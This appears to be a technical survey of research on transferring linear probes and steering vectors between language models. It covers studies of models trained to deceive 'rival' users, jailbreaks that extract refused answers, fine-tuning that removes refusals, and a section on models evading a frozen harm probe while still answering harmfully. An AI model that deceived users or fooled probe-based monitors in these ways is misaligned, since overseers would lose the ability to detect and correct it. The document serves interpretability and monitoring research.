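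Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to a signal, as with backtracking, but it can also supply the signal for a response that the base model already has. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a study of how models give in to biasing cues in a prompt, measured how SFT changed Llama-3.1-8B's average activation on prompts without such cues. Adding this change to the activations at layer 12 raised the rate of giving in from 18 to 87 percent, while adding a random direction of about the same length left it at 18 percent.

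A second vector, computed from the base model alone, raised the rate to 53 percent. It was the change in average activation when eight generic turns of dialogue preceded the prompt. This suggests that SFT, in part, put the model permanently into a state that a conversation can also produce. The base model could already respond to the cues, so the added vector only had to trigger that response.

### Steering between models without shared weights

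Steering vectors can transfer without a map between models that share a base. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) exchanged steering vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning among the base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5, and between two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Measured in the same way as the transferred share, most exchanges kept a non-trivial part of the gain that the recipient achieved with its own vectors.

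Transferring a direction between models of different sizes requires a learned map, even when the models belong to the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* carried vectors from the smaller Gemma 2 model to the larger one and changed the language of its responses. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered Llama-3-8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models, after fitting a linear map between the models' token embeddings.

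Mapping a steering vector requires some care. If the map sends an activation h to Ah + p, the difference between two activations h₁ and h₀ becomes

(Ah₁ + p) − (Ah₀ + p) = A(h₁ − h₀).

If an affine map takes an activation x in one model to Ax + p in another, a steering vector v should become Av, because v is a difference between two activations and the offset p cancels. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which steers large models with vectors from smaller ones, uses Av + p instead. Adding p pushes the activations the same way whatever the behaviour, so a successful steering result needs a control that adds p alone.

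Sadeghi and Becker made the most direct comparison of probing and steering between unrelated model families. They mapped directions for truthfulness and review sentiment between instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which gave 12 combinations of source, target and property. To compare steering vectors fairly, they scaled each one to change the target's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

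The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the native probe's AUC above chance. The transferred steering vectors had 44 to 93 percent of the native vector's effect, and in 11 of the 12 combinations this share was smaller than the probe's. By the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, however, nine of the 12 combinations were inconclusive.

The measure also favours probes, because AUC can't exceed 1. If a native probe has an AUC of 0.97 and a transferred probe keeps 85 percent of the part above 0.5, the transferred probe's AUC is 0.90. But it keeps only 68 percent of the class separation d′, 1.81 out of 2.66. Measured by d′, the transferred probes kept 65 to 79 percent and did better than steering in nine of the 12 cases.

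The difference between steering and probing was clearer for a third property. Sadeghi and Becker computed a direction for trivia questions that a model couldn't answer correctly in six attempts. Steering along the native direction made each model abstain 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where its wrong answers had been inconsistent. The transferred vectors achieved 30 to 79 percent of that gain, while transferred probes kept 82 to 92 percent of the separation.

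These differences may partly come from the maps. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on neutral text, where the maps explained 48 to 70 percent of the variance in the target's activations. On the texts about truth and sentiment, they explained only 13 to 47 percent. The probes and steering vectors were also different directions, and each needed its own map. A weaker steering effect therefore doesn't prove that the target uses the property differently, because the map may have lost part of the vector.

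## When has a property stayed readable while the output stopped depending on it?

No published study appears to have fully shown this for a transferred probe. To show it, a study would have to measure three things in the same fine-tuned model: the accuracy of a probe trained on the source model, the fine-tuned model's behaviour, and the effect of intervening on what the probe reads. The probe would have to stay accurate, and the intervention would have to change the output in the source model but not in the fine-tuned model.

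Several studies come close to showing this. The clearest evidence comes from models that gave one group of users the same answer every time, although a probe could still read the correct answer perfectly. But the researcher trained that probe on the finished models, not on earlier ones.

### Counting letters

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers on artificial tasks, so they knew which abilities each model had before fine-tuning. Their main model, with six layers and about 3 million parameters, learned five kinds of task on strings of letters, including counting how often a given letter occurs. They then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b.

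In some versions, the model almost always had to count a's in pretraining, and every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a. The model could then get every fine-tuning count of b's right by counting a's and adding one. This shortcut correctly gives 7 for a string with six a's and seven b's, but it also gives 7 for a string with six a's and three b's, where the correct answer is 3.

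After this fine-tuning, the model soon stopped giving the correct count of a. Jain and colleagues fitted new linear probes to each layer and tested them on strings where the shortcut didn't hold. The probes usually recovered the count of a about as well as in the pretrained model. They did worse only when b had been rare in pretraining and the fine-tuning used the higher of two learning rates.

At the lower learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored performance on the old task and damaged performance on the new one. Jain and colleagues chose these neurons by estimating how much removing each would reduce errors on the old task. They call the change made by fine-tuning a "wrapper" because the model still computes the old result, and a few neurons turn it into the new answer.

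With such a wrapper, the model no longer outputs the old property itself, but its answer still depends on it. If the answer is one more than the count of a, changing that count inside the network from 6 to 9 should change the answer from 7 to 10.

A model fine-tuned without the shortcut has to count b directly, so it might ignore a. Probes could still read the count of a in most of these models. Jain and colleagues examined them by probing, pruning, retraining and inspecting attention, but none of these methods changes the count of a inside the network to see whether the answer changes.

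Another experiment by Jain and colleagues comes closer to a hidden loss. In pretraining, three symbols meant "count". The first appeared with a, b and c, and the other two only with a. They then fine-tuned the model to count b using the first symbol. After that, the model failed to count a when prompted with the first symbol. With either of the other symbols it counted a perfectly, provided that b had been common enough in pretraining. Probes recovered the count of a from the middle layers in both cases, so the model computed the count on both kinds of prompt but reported it on only one.

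Jain and colleagues also retrained the model on the old task and measured how quickly the old ability returned. This took between 100 and 1,000 steps if b had been common in pretraining and about 3,000 if b had been rare. By comparison, a model that had originally learned to count b took 4,500 steps to learn to count a for the first time.

They repeated the test on small models that write children's stories, which they had fine-tuned in six ways to stop using plot twists. In two of the six versions, twists fell to 12 percent of stories, the same as in a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training to write twists, these two versions used them in 44 and 56 percent of stories, and the control in 31 percent. The other four versions still wrote twists in 31 to 69 percent of stories before any retraining.

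### Toxic text in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a real language model, GPT-2 medium, before and after training it to be less toxic. They looked at its feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Each neuron in such a block has a key vector k and a value vector v, and the block adds

σ(k₁·x)v₁ + σ(k₂·x)v₂ + …

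to the residual stream. The function σ is close to zero for negative inputs and lets positive ones through. The key therefore decides when the neuron is active, and the value is what the neuron then contributes.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer to recognise toxic comments. It was 94 percent accurate, though they don't report the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. They searched for value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found several that promote insults and swear words. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245 on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. So this direction could change the source model's output.

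Next they trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The dispreferred continuations were toxic text that GPT-2 itself generated while steered by the same probe. DPO reduced the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Many small changes in earlier layers had together shifted the residual stream, so the toxic neurons activated less.

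To undo this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by 10. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, close to its original value.

Suppose a neuron activates when k·x is above 1. For some prompt, k·x is 1.5 before DPO and 0.8 afterwards, so DPO switches the neuron off. Multiplying the key by 10 raises 0.8 to 8, which makes the neuron far more active than it was before DPO. A prompt with k·x = 0.2, which never activated the neuron, now reaches 2 and activates it too. The experiment therefore shows that these neurons can still make the model toxic if they are activated strongly enough, but not that DPO worked only by reducing their activation. Lee and colleagues report no control in which they scaled other keys.

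The study is often relevant to arguments about hidden abilities, but it provides little evidence about probes. A set of weights survived DPO, whereas a probe reads activations, which DPO changed. Lee and colleagues didn't run their probe on the DPO model or subtract its direction there, so we don't know whether the probe stayed accurate or whether its direction still had an effect.

Jain and colleagues located the change in a few neurons, often in the later half of the network, while Lee and colleagues found a small shift spread over many layers. Lee and colleagues suspect that the shift is small and spread out because preference training penalises departures from the original model. A shift like this can move a transferred probe's scores at almost any layer.

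### Answers that a chat model refuses to give

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) tested probes trained on the source model. They asked Yi-6B and two sizes of Gemma 2, all chat models, for numbers that such models usually refuse to give, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. These questions often have no reliable answer, so the aim was to predict the number the model gives when a jailbreak gets past the refusal.

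Each model read the neutral phrase "This document describes" followed by the name of a country, occupation, politician or invented person. A linear probe then predicted the model's jailbroken answer from the activation at the last token. For the larger Gemma model, the predictions correlated with the answers at around 0.7, and above 0.9 for some questions. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer did best on the evaluation data.

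The base models don't refuse, so Shrivastava and Holtzman could ask them directly. They trained probes on the base models' activations and answers, then applied them unchanged to the chat models. For many questions, especially those about countries, the transferred probes predicted the chat model's jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model itself. For politicians and invented names, the transferred probes often did much worse.

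This shows that a transferred probe can read something that the chat model doesn't say when asked normally. Shrivastava and Holtzman go further and argue that the chat models actively use the information. Their evidence is that the probes' predictions agree with the models' choices between pairs. They showed a chat model up to 15,000 random pairs from each group and asked, for example, which of two countries has more income inequality. They then summarised the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score s so that

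probability of choosing A over B = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)).

For instance, an item that scores 1.1 higher than another wins 75 percent of the time. In the larger Gemma model, these scores had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the probe's predictions for two attributes of occupations, average IQ and the share of women.

This evidence is only correlational, because Shrivastava and Holtzman never changed an activation to see whether the model's choices changed too. They had also trained these probes on the chat model to predict its jailbroken answers, and they needed a jailbreak to get the comparisons. The correlation therefore mainly shows that the model answers two versions of the same question consistently. A model that relied on a different part of its activations would produce the same result.

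A direct test would change the activation along the probe's direction while the model reads about one occupation, then check whether that occupation wins more comparisons. The paper's discussion is more cautious than its abstract, expressing "preliminary confidence" that the model's decisions involve these representations.

### Harmfulness after training to comply

A company would worry most about a hidden loss in which the model still classifies harmful requests as harmful but no longer refuses them. Zhao and colleagues (2025) report something close to this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's classification of the request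 as harmful or harmless.

Zhao and colleagues then looked at models that had been adversarially fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. The fine-tuning hardly changed the models' internal judgement of harmfulness. Latent Guard, a detector they built on this signal, also withstood such fine-tuning. Across several types of jailbreak, it did as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to filter unsafe content.

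This doesn't yet show that the fine-tuned models' output is independent of the harmfulness signal. A model that complies could still use the signal to add warnings or leave out details. Testing this would require steering the fine-tuned model along the harmfulness direction, or removing the signal, and comparing its responses. The paper's abstract presents steering as evidence that the two directions are distinct, not as a test of models trained to comply.

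According to the project's web page, fine-tuning also had little effect on the internal signal for refusal. If both signals survive and the model still complies, fine-tuning most likely changed how later layers turn the signals into words. That would be a real case of the earlier numerical example, where two target models had identical probe scores but different outputs.

But the harm signal doesn't survive every attack. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks can suppress both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction before the model starts to answer. It proposes a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions in the prompt and the response.

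### Models that answer rivals differently

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which a system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. Each prompt assigns one letter to 0 and another to 1, and the model replies with a single letter. Because the letters change from prompt to prompt, a probe for the bit can't succeed just by reading which letter the model is about to produce.

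Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to reward models for telling allies the true value of a bit and rivals the opposite value. Some models learned to give rivals a false answer every time. Two others, a Llama-3.1-8B and a Mistral-7B, told allies the truth but always gave rivals the same answer, whatever the bit was. The Llama model always told rivals that the bit was 1, so its answer was true when the bit was 1 and false when it was 0.

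So the answers these two models gave rivals didn't depend on the bit, yet a linear probe read it from the last layer with an AUC of 1.000 on held-out rival prompts. A third model, trained from the same Llama base on the same task but with different step and batch sizes, gave rivals the false answer every time. Those answers depended completely on the bit, because the model had to know it to state the opposite. The probe's AUC was also 1.000 in that model, so a perfect score didn't show whether a model used the bit when answering rivals.

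Jayabahu trained each probe on the model being tested, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe trained on the base model would have stayed accurate. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input instead of something the model computed. Jayabahu recorded only which letter was more probable, so the probabilities themselves may still have varied slightly with the bit.

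#### A probe that seems to lose the truth

The study mainly examines a different problem. If the training examples for a truth probe all come from allies, the bit always matches the answer the model should give, so the probe can learn either one. On rival prompts the two are opposites, so a probe that learned the answer ranks every case the wrong way round.

Suppose the probe scores a rival prompt +1 when the model should answer 1 and −1 when it should answer 0. The score is then −1 when the bit is 1 and +1 when the bit is 0, so the probe has an AUC of 1 for the answer and 0 for the truth. The two AUCs always add up to 1, whatever the model does internally.

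In a Gemma-2-9B model that always gave rivals a false answer, the truth could still be read from the last layer by a probe trained on both ally and rival prompts, which had an AUC of 1.000. On the same activations, the probe trained only on ally prompts had an average AUC of 0.006 over three training runs, which an auditor could easily mistake for a sign that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The probe trained on both kinds of prompts had about twice as many training examples and needed labelled examples of deception, which an auditor may not have.

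Refitting can create the same problem even if the model hasn't changed. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Probes refitted on the ally prompts for each wording had AUCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on the rival prompts, while a single frozen probe, trained with a reference wording, had AUCs between 0.875 and 1.000. So a refitted probe is a good baseline only if its training examples can separate the property from the model's answer.

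#### Steering and removal

Jayabahu also tested whether pushing activations along the direction of the accurate truth probe, which was trained on both kinds of prompt, changes the answers. In the Gemma model that always gave rivals false answers, pushes of up to 8.6 percent of the activation's typical length produced no true answers in 1,000 rival prompts at each strength. The rate of true answers at each strength is therefore below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence.

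But the unsteered model also gave no true answers, so the test could not have detected a push that made false answers more likely. Jayabahu pointed out this floor effect and repeated the test on a Gemma model that had only been told to deceive rivals and still told them the truth about 20 percent of the time. Small pushes had no clear effect there either, and the rate of true answers stayed between 21 and 23 percent.

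Larger pushes had mixed results. In the reward-trained Gemma model, pushes of up to 1.35 times the activation's typical length produced at most 2 true answers in 1,000. In a reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B, a push of 2.18 times that length made 57 percent of the answers true when the bit was 1. A push this large may disrupt the model instead of showing how it normally works.

The ally-trained probe detected truth less accurately, but steering along its direction changed the answers more. In the instructed Gemma model, this steering raised the share of true answers when the bit was 1 from 16 to 93 percent, compared with 37 to 52 percent for the accurate truth direction. In the Qwen model, steering along the ally-trained direction made all of these answers true at half the steering strength that the accurate direction needed.

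Jayabahu added the same push to every prompt, so these effects don't show that the model uses the truth. A push towards "1" makes answers true when the bit is 1 and false when it is 0. In the two models with room to move either way, the ally-trained direction mostly had these opposite effects. Jayabahu concludes that the test can't distinguish between the model using the bit and the push simply favouring one answer.

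The direction of the effect also suggests that the push acted on the answer itself. If the instructed Gemma model read the bit at this layer and then reversed it for rivals, a push towards "the bit is 1" should have made it answer 0, but it answered 1 more often.

Removing the direction was inconclusive for a different reason. The reward-trained Gemma model still told allies the truth every time after the removal, but a refitted probe recovered the bit with an AUC of 1.000. Jayabahu then used INLP to remove up to eight directions. At layer 32, the refitted probes fell to between 0.59 and 0.61 once two or more directions were gone, still slightly above the 0.58 or so that probes reached on shuffled labels. At layer 24, they never fell below 0.91. Behaviour hardly changed in any of these tests, but because some of the bit always remained, they can't show that the model doesn't use it.

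Copying the whole activation from an ally prompt into a rival prompt did change the answer, in up to 100 percent of cases. But the copied activation also encoded that the user is an ally, which could have changed the answer even if the bit had no effect.

### What each study measured

The argument that harmfulness stays readable in chat models while their outputs stop depending on it combines separate studies. Tsatsos found that harm probes keep their AUC in chat models, and Du and colleagues found that refusal directions from base models have little effect there. Zhao and colleagues' results weaken the argument further, because a probe for harmful requests and a direction for refusal may represent different things. Nobody has shown that a harm probe's direction used to affect refusals but no longer does in a chat model where the probe still works.

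*Represented but misread* comes closest to measuring everything together. It used probes trained on the base model, recorded the models' answers and copied whole activations between versions of a model. Because it copied whole activations, it didn't test the probe's direction specifically.

The table includes the truth experiment by Du and colleagues for comparison. They measured all three things in the same chat model, and the direction still worked.

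| Case | Was a source-trained probe accurate in the target? | What happened to behaviour? | What did the intervention change in the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, Jain and colleagues | not tested; refitted probes were accurate | the model stopped giving the old count | removing a few neurons restored the old count; nobody altered the count itself |
| Toxicity, Lee and colleagues | not tested | toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 | scaling seven keys restored toxicity; nobody tested the probe's direction |
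| Refused answers, Shrivastava and Holtzman | yes, for many questions | the chat model refuses unless jailbroken | no intervention |
| Harmfulness, Zhao and colleagues | the harm signal persisted; unclear whether the probe was frozen | models trained to comply | steering, apparently not after that training |
| Secret bit, same answer to all rivals, Jayabahu | not tested; probes trained on the target scored 1.000 | answers to rivals didn't vary with the bit | only the bit in the prompt varied |
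| Secret bit, false answers to all rivals, Jayabahu | not tested; probes trained on the target scored 1.000 | answers to rivals were always the opposite of the bit | steering and removal were inconclusive |
| AI authorship, *Represented but misread* | yes, on the tokens of the text | Apertus lost the ability | copying whole activations located the change |
| Refusal, Du and colleagues | not tested | the chat model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests | removing the base direction left 95 percent |
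| Truth, Du and colleagues | yes, 81 to 99 percent | the chat model judges statements true or false | steering worked as well as with the native direction; nobody tested removal |

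## How should accuracy and intervention results be read together, and does a monitor need a causal direction?

An auditor who moves a probe to a new model can ask three yes-or-no questions. Does the transferred probe still rank examples well? Does ablating the transferred direction change the model's behaviour more than ablating a random one? Does ablating the native direction change it more than ablating a random one? The table lists the eight possible combinations of answers. Each conclusion is provisional until the auditor has ruled out the alternative explanation in the last column.

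| Transferred probe accurate? | Transferred direction effective? | Native direction effective? | What this supports | What to rule out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | the output still depends on something along the old direction | the direction also carries length or topic |
| yes | yes | no | the output depends on the old direction, and the native one is a poor estimate | ablating the old direction damages the model in general |
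| yes | no | yes | the property is readable along the old direction, but the output depends on another | the two ablations erased different amounts of the property |
| yes | no | no | the property may be readable but unused | a second copy, compensation, or a behaviour too rare to fall |
| no | yes | yes | the output still depends on the old direction, though its scores no longer separate the classes | a moved threshold, if the auditor measured accuracy instead of AUC |
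| no | yes | no | the ablation probably removes something other than the property | general damage to the model |
| no | no | yes | the property has moved, and the output depends on its new direction | the native direction encodes the model's answer instead of the property |
| no | no | no | the property may no longer be linearly readable here | the property moved to another layer or position, or the behaviour is too rare to fall |

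An accurate probe with two ineffective directions is the easiest combination to misread because it looks like a hidden loss. If the model refuses only 4 of 200 harmful requests, an ablation that halves its refusals changes only two answers, and a change that small could easily be due to chance. The auditor needs prompts that the model refuses more often.

The opposite problem arises when the model refuses nearly everything. Suppose its score for refusing exceeds its score for complying by 6, and ablation reduces this margin to 2. The model still refuses every time, so counting refusals shows no effect even though the margin fell by two thirds. Recording the margin reveals the change.

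Ablating a direction can miss a real dependence if the model compensates for the loss or holds a second copy of the information. In a Mamba model that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, ablating any single direction had no clearly different effect from ablating a random one. But copying the whole activation at layer 22 from a clean run into a corrupted one restored 97.5 percent of the difference in output.

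### A worked test sequence

Suppose a company has fine-tuned its chat model into a customer-service assistant and wants to know whether the assistant's refusals still depend on what the company's old harm probe detects. It tests both models on 400 harmful requests and 400 harmless ones with similar wording. The old model refuses 80 percent of the harmful requests and 2 percent of the harmless ones, a gap of 78 points. The assistant refuses 72 percent of the harmful requests and 3 percent of the harmless ones, a gap of 69 points.

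The company starts with the probes because they need only one pass per prompt and no generated answers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) recommends finding the layers where a probe along the candidate direction is informative, then intervening there first. The old probe has an AUC of 0.94 on the old model and 0.93 on the assistant, where a refitted probe reaches 0.95. With 400 prompts per class, the standard error is about 0.01, so these differences mean little. The old direction still separates harmful from harmless requests. However, the share of harmless requests above the old threshold has risen from 1 to 6 percent, so the company needs to reset the threshold.

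Comparing AUCs is safer than comparing average scores at this step. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) scored a model and 30 versions of it, each fine-tuned to play a persona, with both the original probe and refitted ones. The refitted probes' weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original's, but the average score still fell by 0.32 when the model changed and by 0.40 when the probe changed.

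The ablations use directions taken from logistic probes. The table shows the refusal gap in percentage points after each intervention, including the full erasures discussed later.

| Intervention | Old model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| none | 78 | 69 |
| remove one random direction | 77 | 68 |
| remove the old model's probe direction | 29 | 66 |
| remove the assistant's native direction | not run | 63 |
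| remove 20 random directions | 76 | 66 |
| erase harm with 20 directions fitted on the same model | 20 | 21 |

In the old model, removing the probe's direction lowers the gap by 48 points more than removing a random direction does. In the assistant, removing the old direction lowers it by only 2 points more than removing a random one, and removing the native direction lowers it by 5 points more. The gap has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so both results are weak evidence of any effect. The native effect is also too small to use as the denominator when calculating a transferred share. The company might conclude that the assistant no longer uses harm information.

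That would be premature, because the ablation removed almost none of the property. A refitted probe still has an AUC of 0.94 after the company subtracts the native direction from the assistant's stored activations, a check that doesn't require running the model again.

The company therefore runs INLP separately on each model to remove 20 directions, after which refitted probes score about 0.51 on both. The assistant's gap falls to 21 points, compared with 66 after removing 20 random directions. That 45-point difference is 65 percent of the assistant's original gap. In the old model, the corresponding difference is 56 points, or 72 percent. The assistant depends on linearly readable harm information nearly as much as the old model did, but no longer on the old direction.

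If the assistant's gap had stayed near 66 points, the result would have suggested a hidden loss at this layer, unless harm information remained in nonlinear form or had been rebuilt.

INLP may also have removed other information that refusals depend on. To test this, the company pairs each harmless request with a harmful one of similar wording and gives the harmless request its partner's values along the 20 directions. The assistant then refuses 55 percent of harmless requests instead of 3 percent. When the values come from another harmless request, it refuses 4 percent. In the opposite swap, refusals of harmful requests fall from 72 to 20 percent. General damage would be unlikely to produce both changes. Swapping the whole activation raises refusals of harmless requests to 61 percent, so swapping only the 20 directions produces most of that effect.

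The company can keep the old probe as a detector, with a new threshold. It shouldn't use the old direction to control refusals.

### Does the detector need a causal direction?

Researchers disagree about whether a probe like this one, which reads a direction the model doesn't depend on, is a sound monitor. One side holds that a monitor needs only a stable correlation with whatever it should flag. This view is close to pragmatic interpretability, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* as improving methods against measurable proxies instead of trying to explain a model's behaviour. They argue that causal analysis is needed to say when success on those proxies should carry over to new conditions. For example, activations may predict refusal because an earlier concept drives both, and the prediction can fail if training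 changes either link.

The case for correlation assumes that probes can detect well without any causal test, and there is good evidence for this. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained falsehood probes on up to 152,980 examples and tested them on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for detecting sabotage. The probes had a higher AUC than the other monitors on two of the three largest models, though they did much worse on the smallest model in each family. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes effectively complement classifiers that have no access to the model's activations for detecting cyber-misuse.

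It also assumes that the correlation lasts, and the evidence for that is mixed. The Gemini work found that probes and language-model classifiers still struggle when the type of input changes. Fine-tuning can make a monitor stale, and Duan recommends rechecking it by default after any training that adapts the weights. Jayabahu cites a case in which deception probes still worked in the domain they came from after reinforcement learning, but probes from other domains got worse.

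This also assumes that someone will notice when the correlation fails. Shire and Kim tested a check that needs no new labels. It estimates the false-positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of the new model's scores on stored harmless prompts. In their first batch of updates, it flagged 92 percent of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90 percent of the others. A rule based on AUC flagged only 2 percent of the cases with such a change. But when an attacker controlled the update, detection of one of three targeted harm categories fell in three of five attempts without triggering either check. A further check on labelled harmful prompts caught all three attempts.

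The other side argues that if a model doesn't depend on what a probe reads, the reading can stop matching the model's behaviour as training continues. There is good evidence for the mismatch itself. Zhao and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests kept their internal harmfulness signal. Shire and Kim describe work on compressed models in which a harm probe's AUC held up but didn't guarantee that the model still refused.

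Choosing a causal direction may not prevent this. Glass and colleagues reduced refusals by editing a model's weights along a refusal direction, but ordinary fine-tuning restored many of those refusals while leaving most of the edit in place. A direction's effect on behaviour can therefore also change with fine-tuning, so an auditor has to retest it after each update.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the monitor is supposed to detect. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and a probe flags 90 percent of them. Further training reduces refusals to 5 percent, and the probe still flags 90 percent. The probe detects harmful requests as well as before, since harmfulness is a property of the input, but it is now wrong most of the time about whether the model will refuse them. A monitor for deception or sabotage is more like a refusal predictor, because it has to predict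 the model's own conduct.

### Training a model against the probe

Training that targets the probe itself is a harder test of whether its reading stays linked to behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probe scores as the only signal for making models less harmful. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored every token, and the training loss was the average over tokens of

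max(0, 1 + z),

where z is the probe's score and a positive score means "harmful". A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, and one at −1 or below adds nothing. A penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary instructions protected its general abilities.

The researchers compared leaving the probe frozen, updating it on the current model's activations after each training step, and retraining it from scratch each time. The starting models were Mistral 7B Instruct, which had little safety training, and a Llama 3 8B from which they had removed refusals. The table shows the results for a single linear probe. Harmfulness is another model's score, from 0 to 1, for the answers to 40 harmful requests. The last column is the AUC of a new probe that the researchers trained on the finished model, at its best layer.

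| Starting model | Probe during training | Harmfulness of answers | New probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | before training | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| | frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| | updated | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| | retrained | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | before training | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| | frozen | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| | updated | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| | retrained | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With the frozen probe, the loss fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. Training had shifted the activations for harmful and harmless text together, towards the probe's harmless side. For example, if harmful tokens average +2 and harmless ones −2, subtracting 3 from every score gives −1 and −5. The average harmful token then adds nothing to the loss, although the two classes are as far apart as before. The training objective caused this shift, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. Resetting the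 threshold might have repaired the monitor, but the researchers didn't test that.

Updating or retraining the probe prevented this evasion, and the answers became much less harmful. The refitted probes' directions rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, so the original probe would have been unreliable on the changing activations.

The new probe's AUC was almost the same in models that complied with harmful requests and in models that mostly didn't. The researchers fitted and tested the probe on a fixed set of labelled answers rather than on each model's own answers, so its AUC measures how well the activations distinguish harmful text from harmless text. That is useful to an auditor, but it provides little evidence about whether the model will produce harmful text.

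The low harmfulness scores also overstate how well the models behaved. Explicit refusals made up at most 1 percent of their answers. Some answers reinterpreted the request, for example by treating a bomb as a dish and giving a recipe, and many, particularly from Mistral, were broken text. The improvement was fragile. One Llama model, trained against 16 nonlinear probes, rose from a harmfulness score of 0.09 to 0.83 after fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, while the standard chat version of Llama stayed at 0.12. The researchers report only behaviour for this test, so we can't tell from it whether a probe would have detected the change.

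The same method raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. New honesty probes still scored 0.98 to 0.99 on text like their training data. On MASK they scored 0.69 to 0.72, slightly below the 0.73 that the untrained model's probe had reached.

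Other results also depend on the training method. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, review work in which preference training against lie detectors produced honesty in some set-ups and evasion in others. They also cite a reinforcement learning study in which models evaded standard linear probes but not attention-based ones. Their own results suggest that using diverse probes and retraining them can keep linear probes useful. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents its findings as evidence against the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's blanket rule that nobody should train against interpretability tools. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda defends research on the question but doesn't know whether using such methods on leading models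 would be beneficial overall.

### Uses that require a causal test

Probe accuracy is a poor guide to finding a direction that steers the model's output. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma-2-2B about invented places and people, such as the capital of Norlandia, and about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 1.000. The difference between the class means also separated them perfectly, but steering with it made the model refuse less and invent more. A direction that produced refusals was nearly at right angles to it (cosine −0.06).

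The same direction can also both detect and control a behaviour. Galeone and colleagues found one that predicted whether the model would wrap its JSON output in code markers. Adding this direction stopped the wrapping on every query, while none of 100 random directions had this effect. The angle between separately built detection and control directions didn't indicate which behaviours could be steered, so the only reliable check is to intervene.

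Using an intervention to suppress a behavior requires evidence that the output depends on what the intervention removes. In the invented example, the probe had an AUC of 0.93, but deleting the old direction would have left nearly all of the assistant's refusals in place. An explanation such as "the model refused this request because it registered harm" requires even stronger evidence. Joshi and colleagues point out that it requires showing what the model would have done on the same request with a different activation, which an average effect over many prompts doesn't establish.

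A system can also use one direction for detection and another for steering. Sadeghi and Becker used a probe to find trivia questions that a model probably couldn't answer, then steered only those towards "I don't know" with a difference-of-means direction. The probe only chose the questions. In Llama, steering every question turned 7 percent of correct answers into abstentions, while steering only the flagged ones did so for 2 percent and kept 65 percent of the gain on uncertain wrong answers. Choosing questions by a simpler signal, the model's uncertainty about its first answer token, kept 90 percent of the gain in Llama while losing 46 percent as many correct answers as steering every question did, but it fell short of the study's criteria in Qwen and Gemma.
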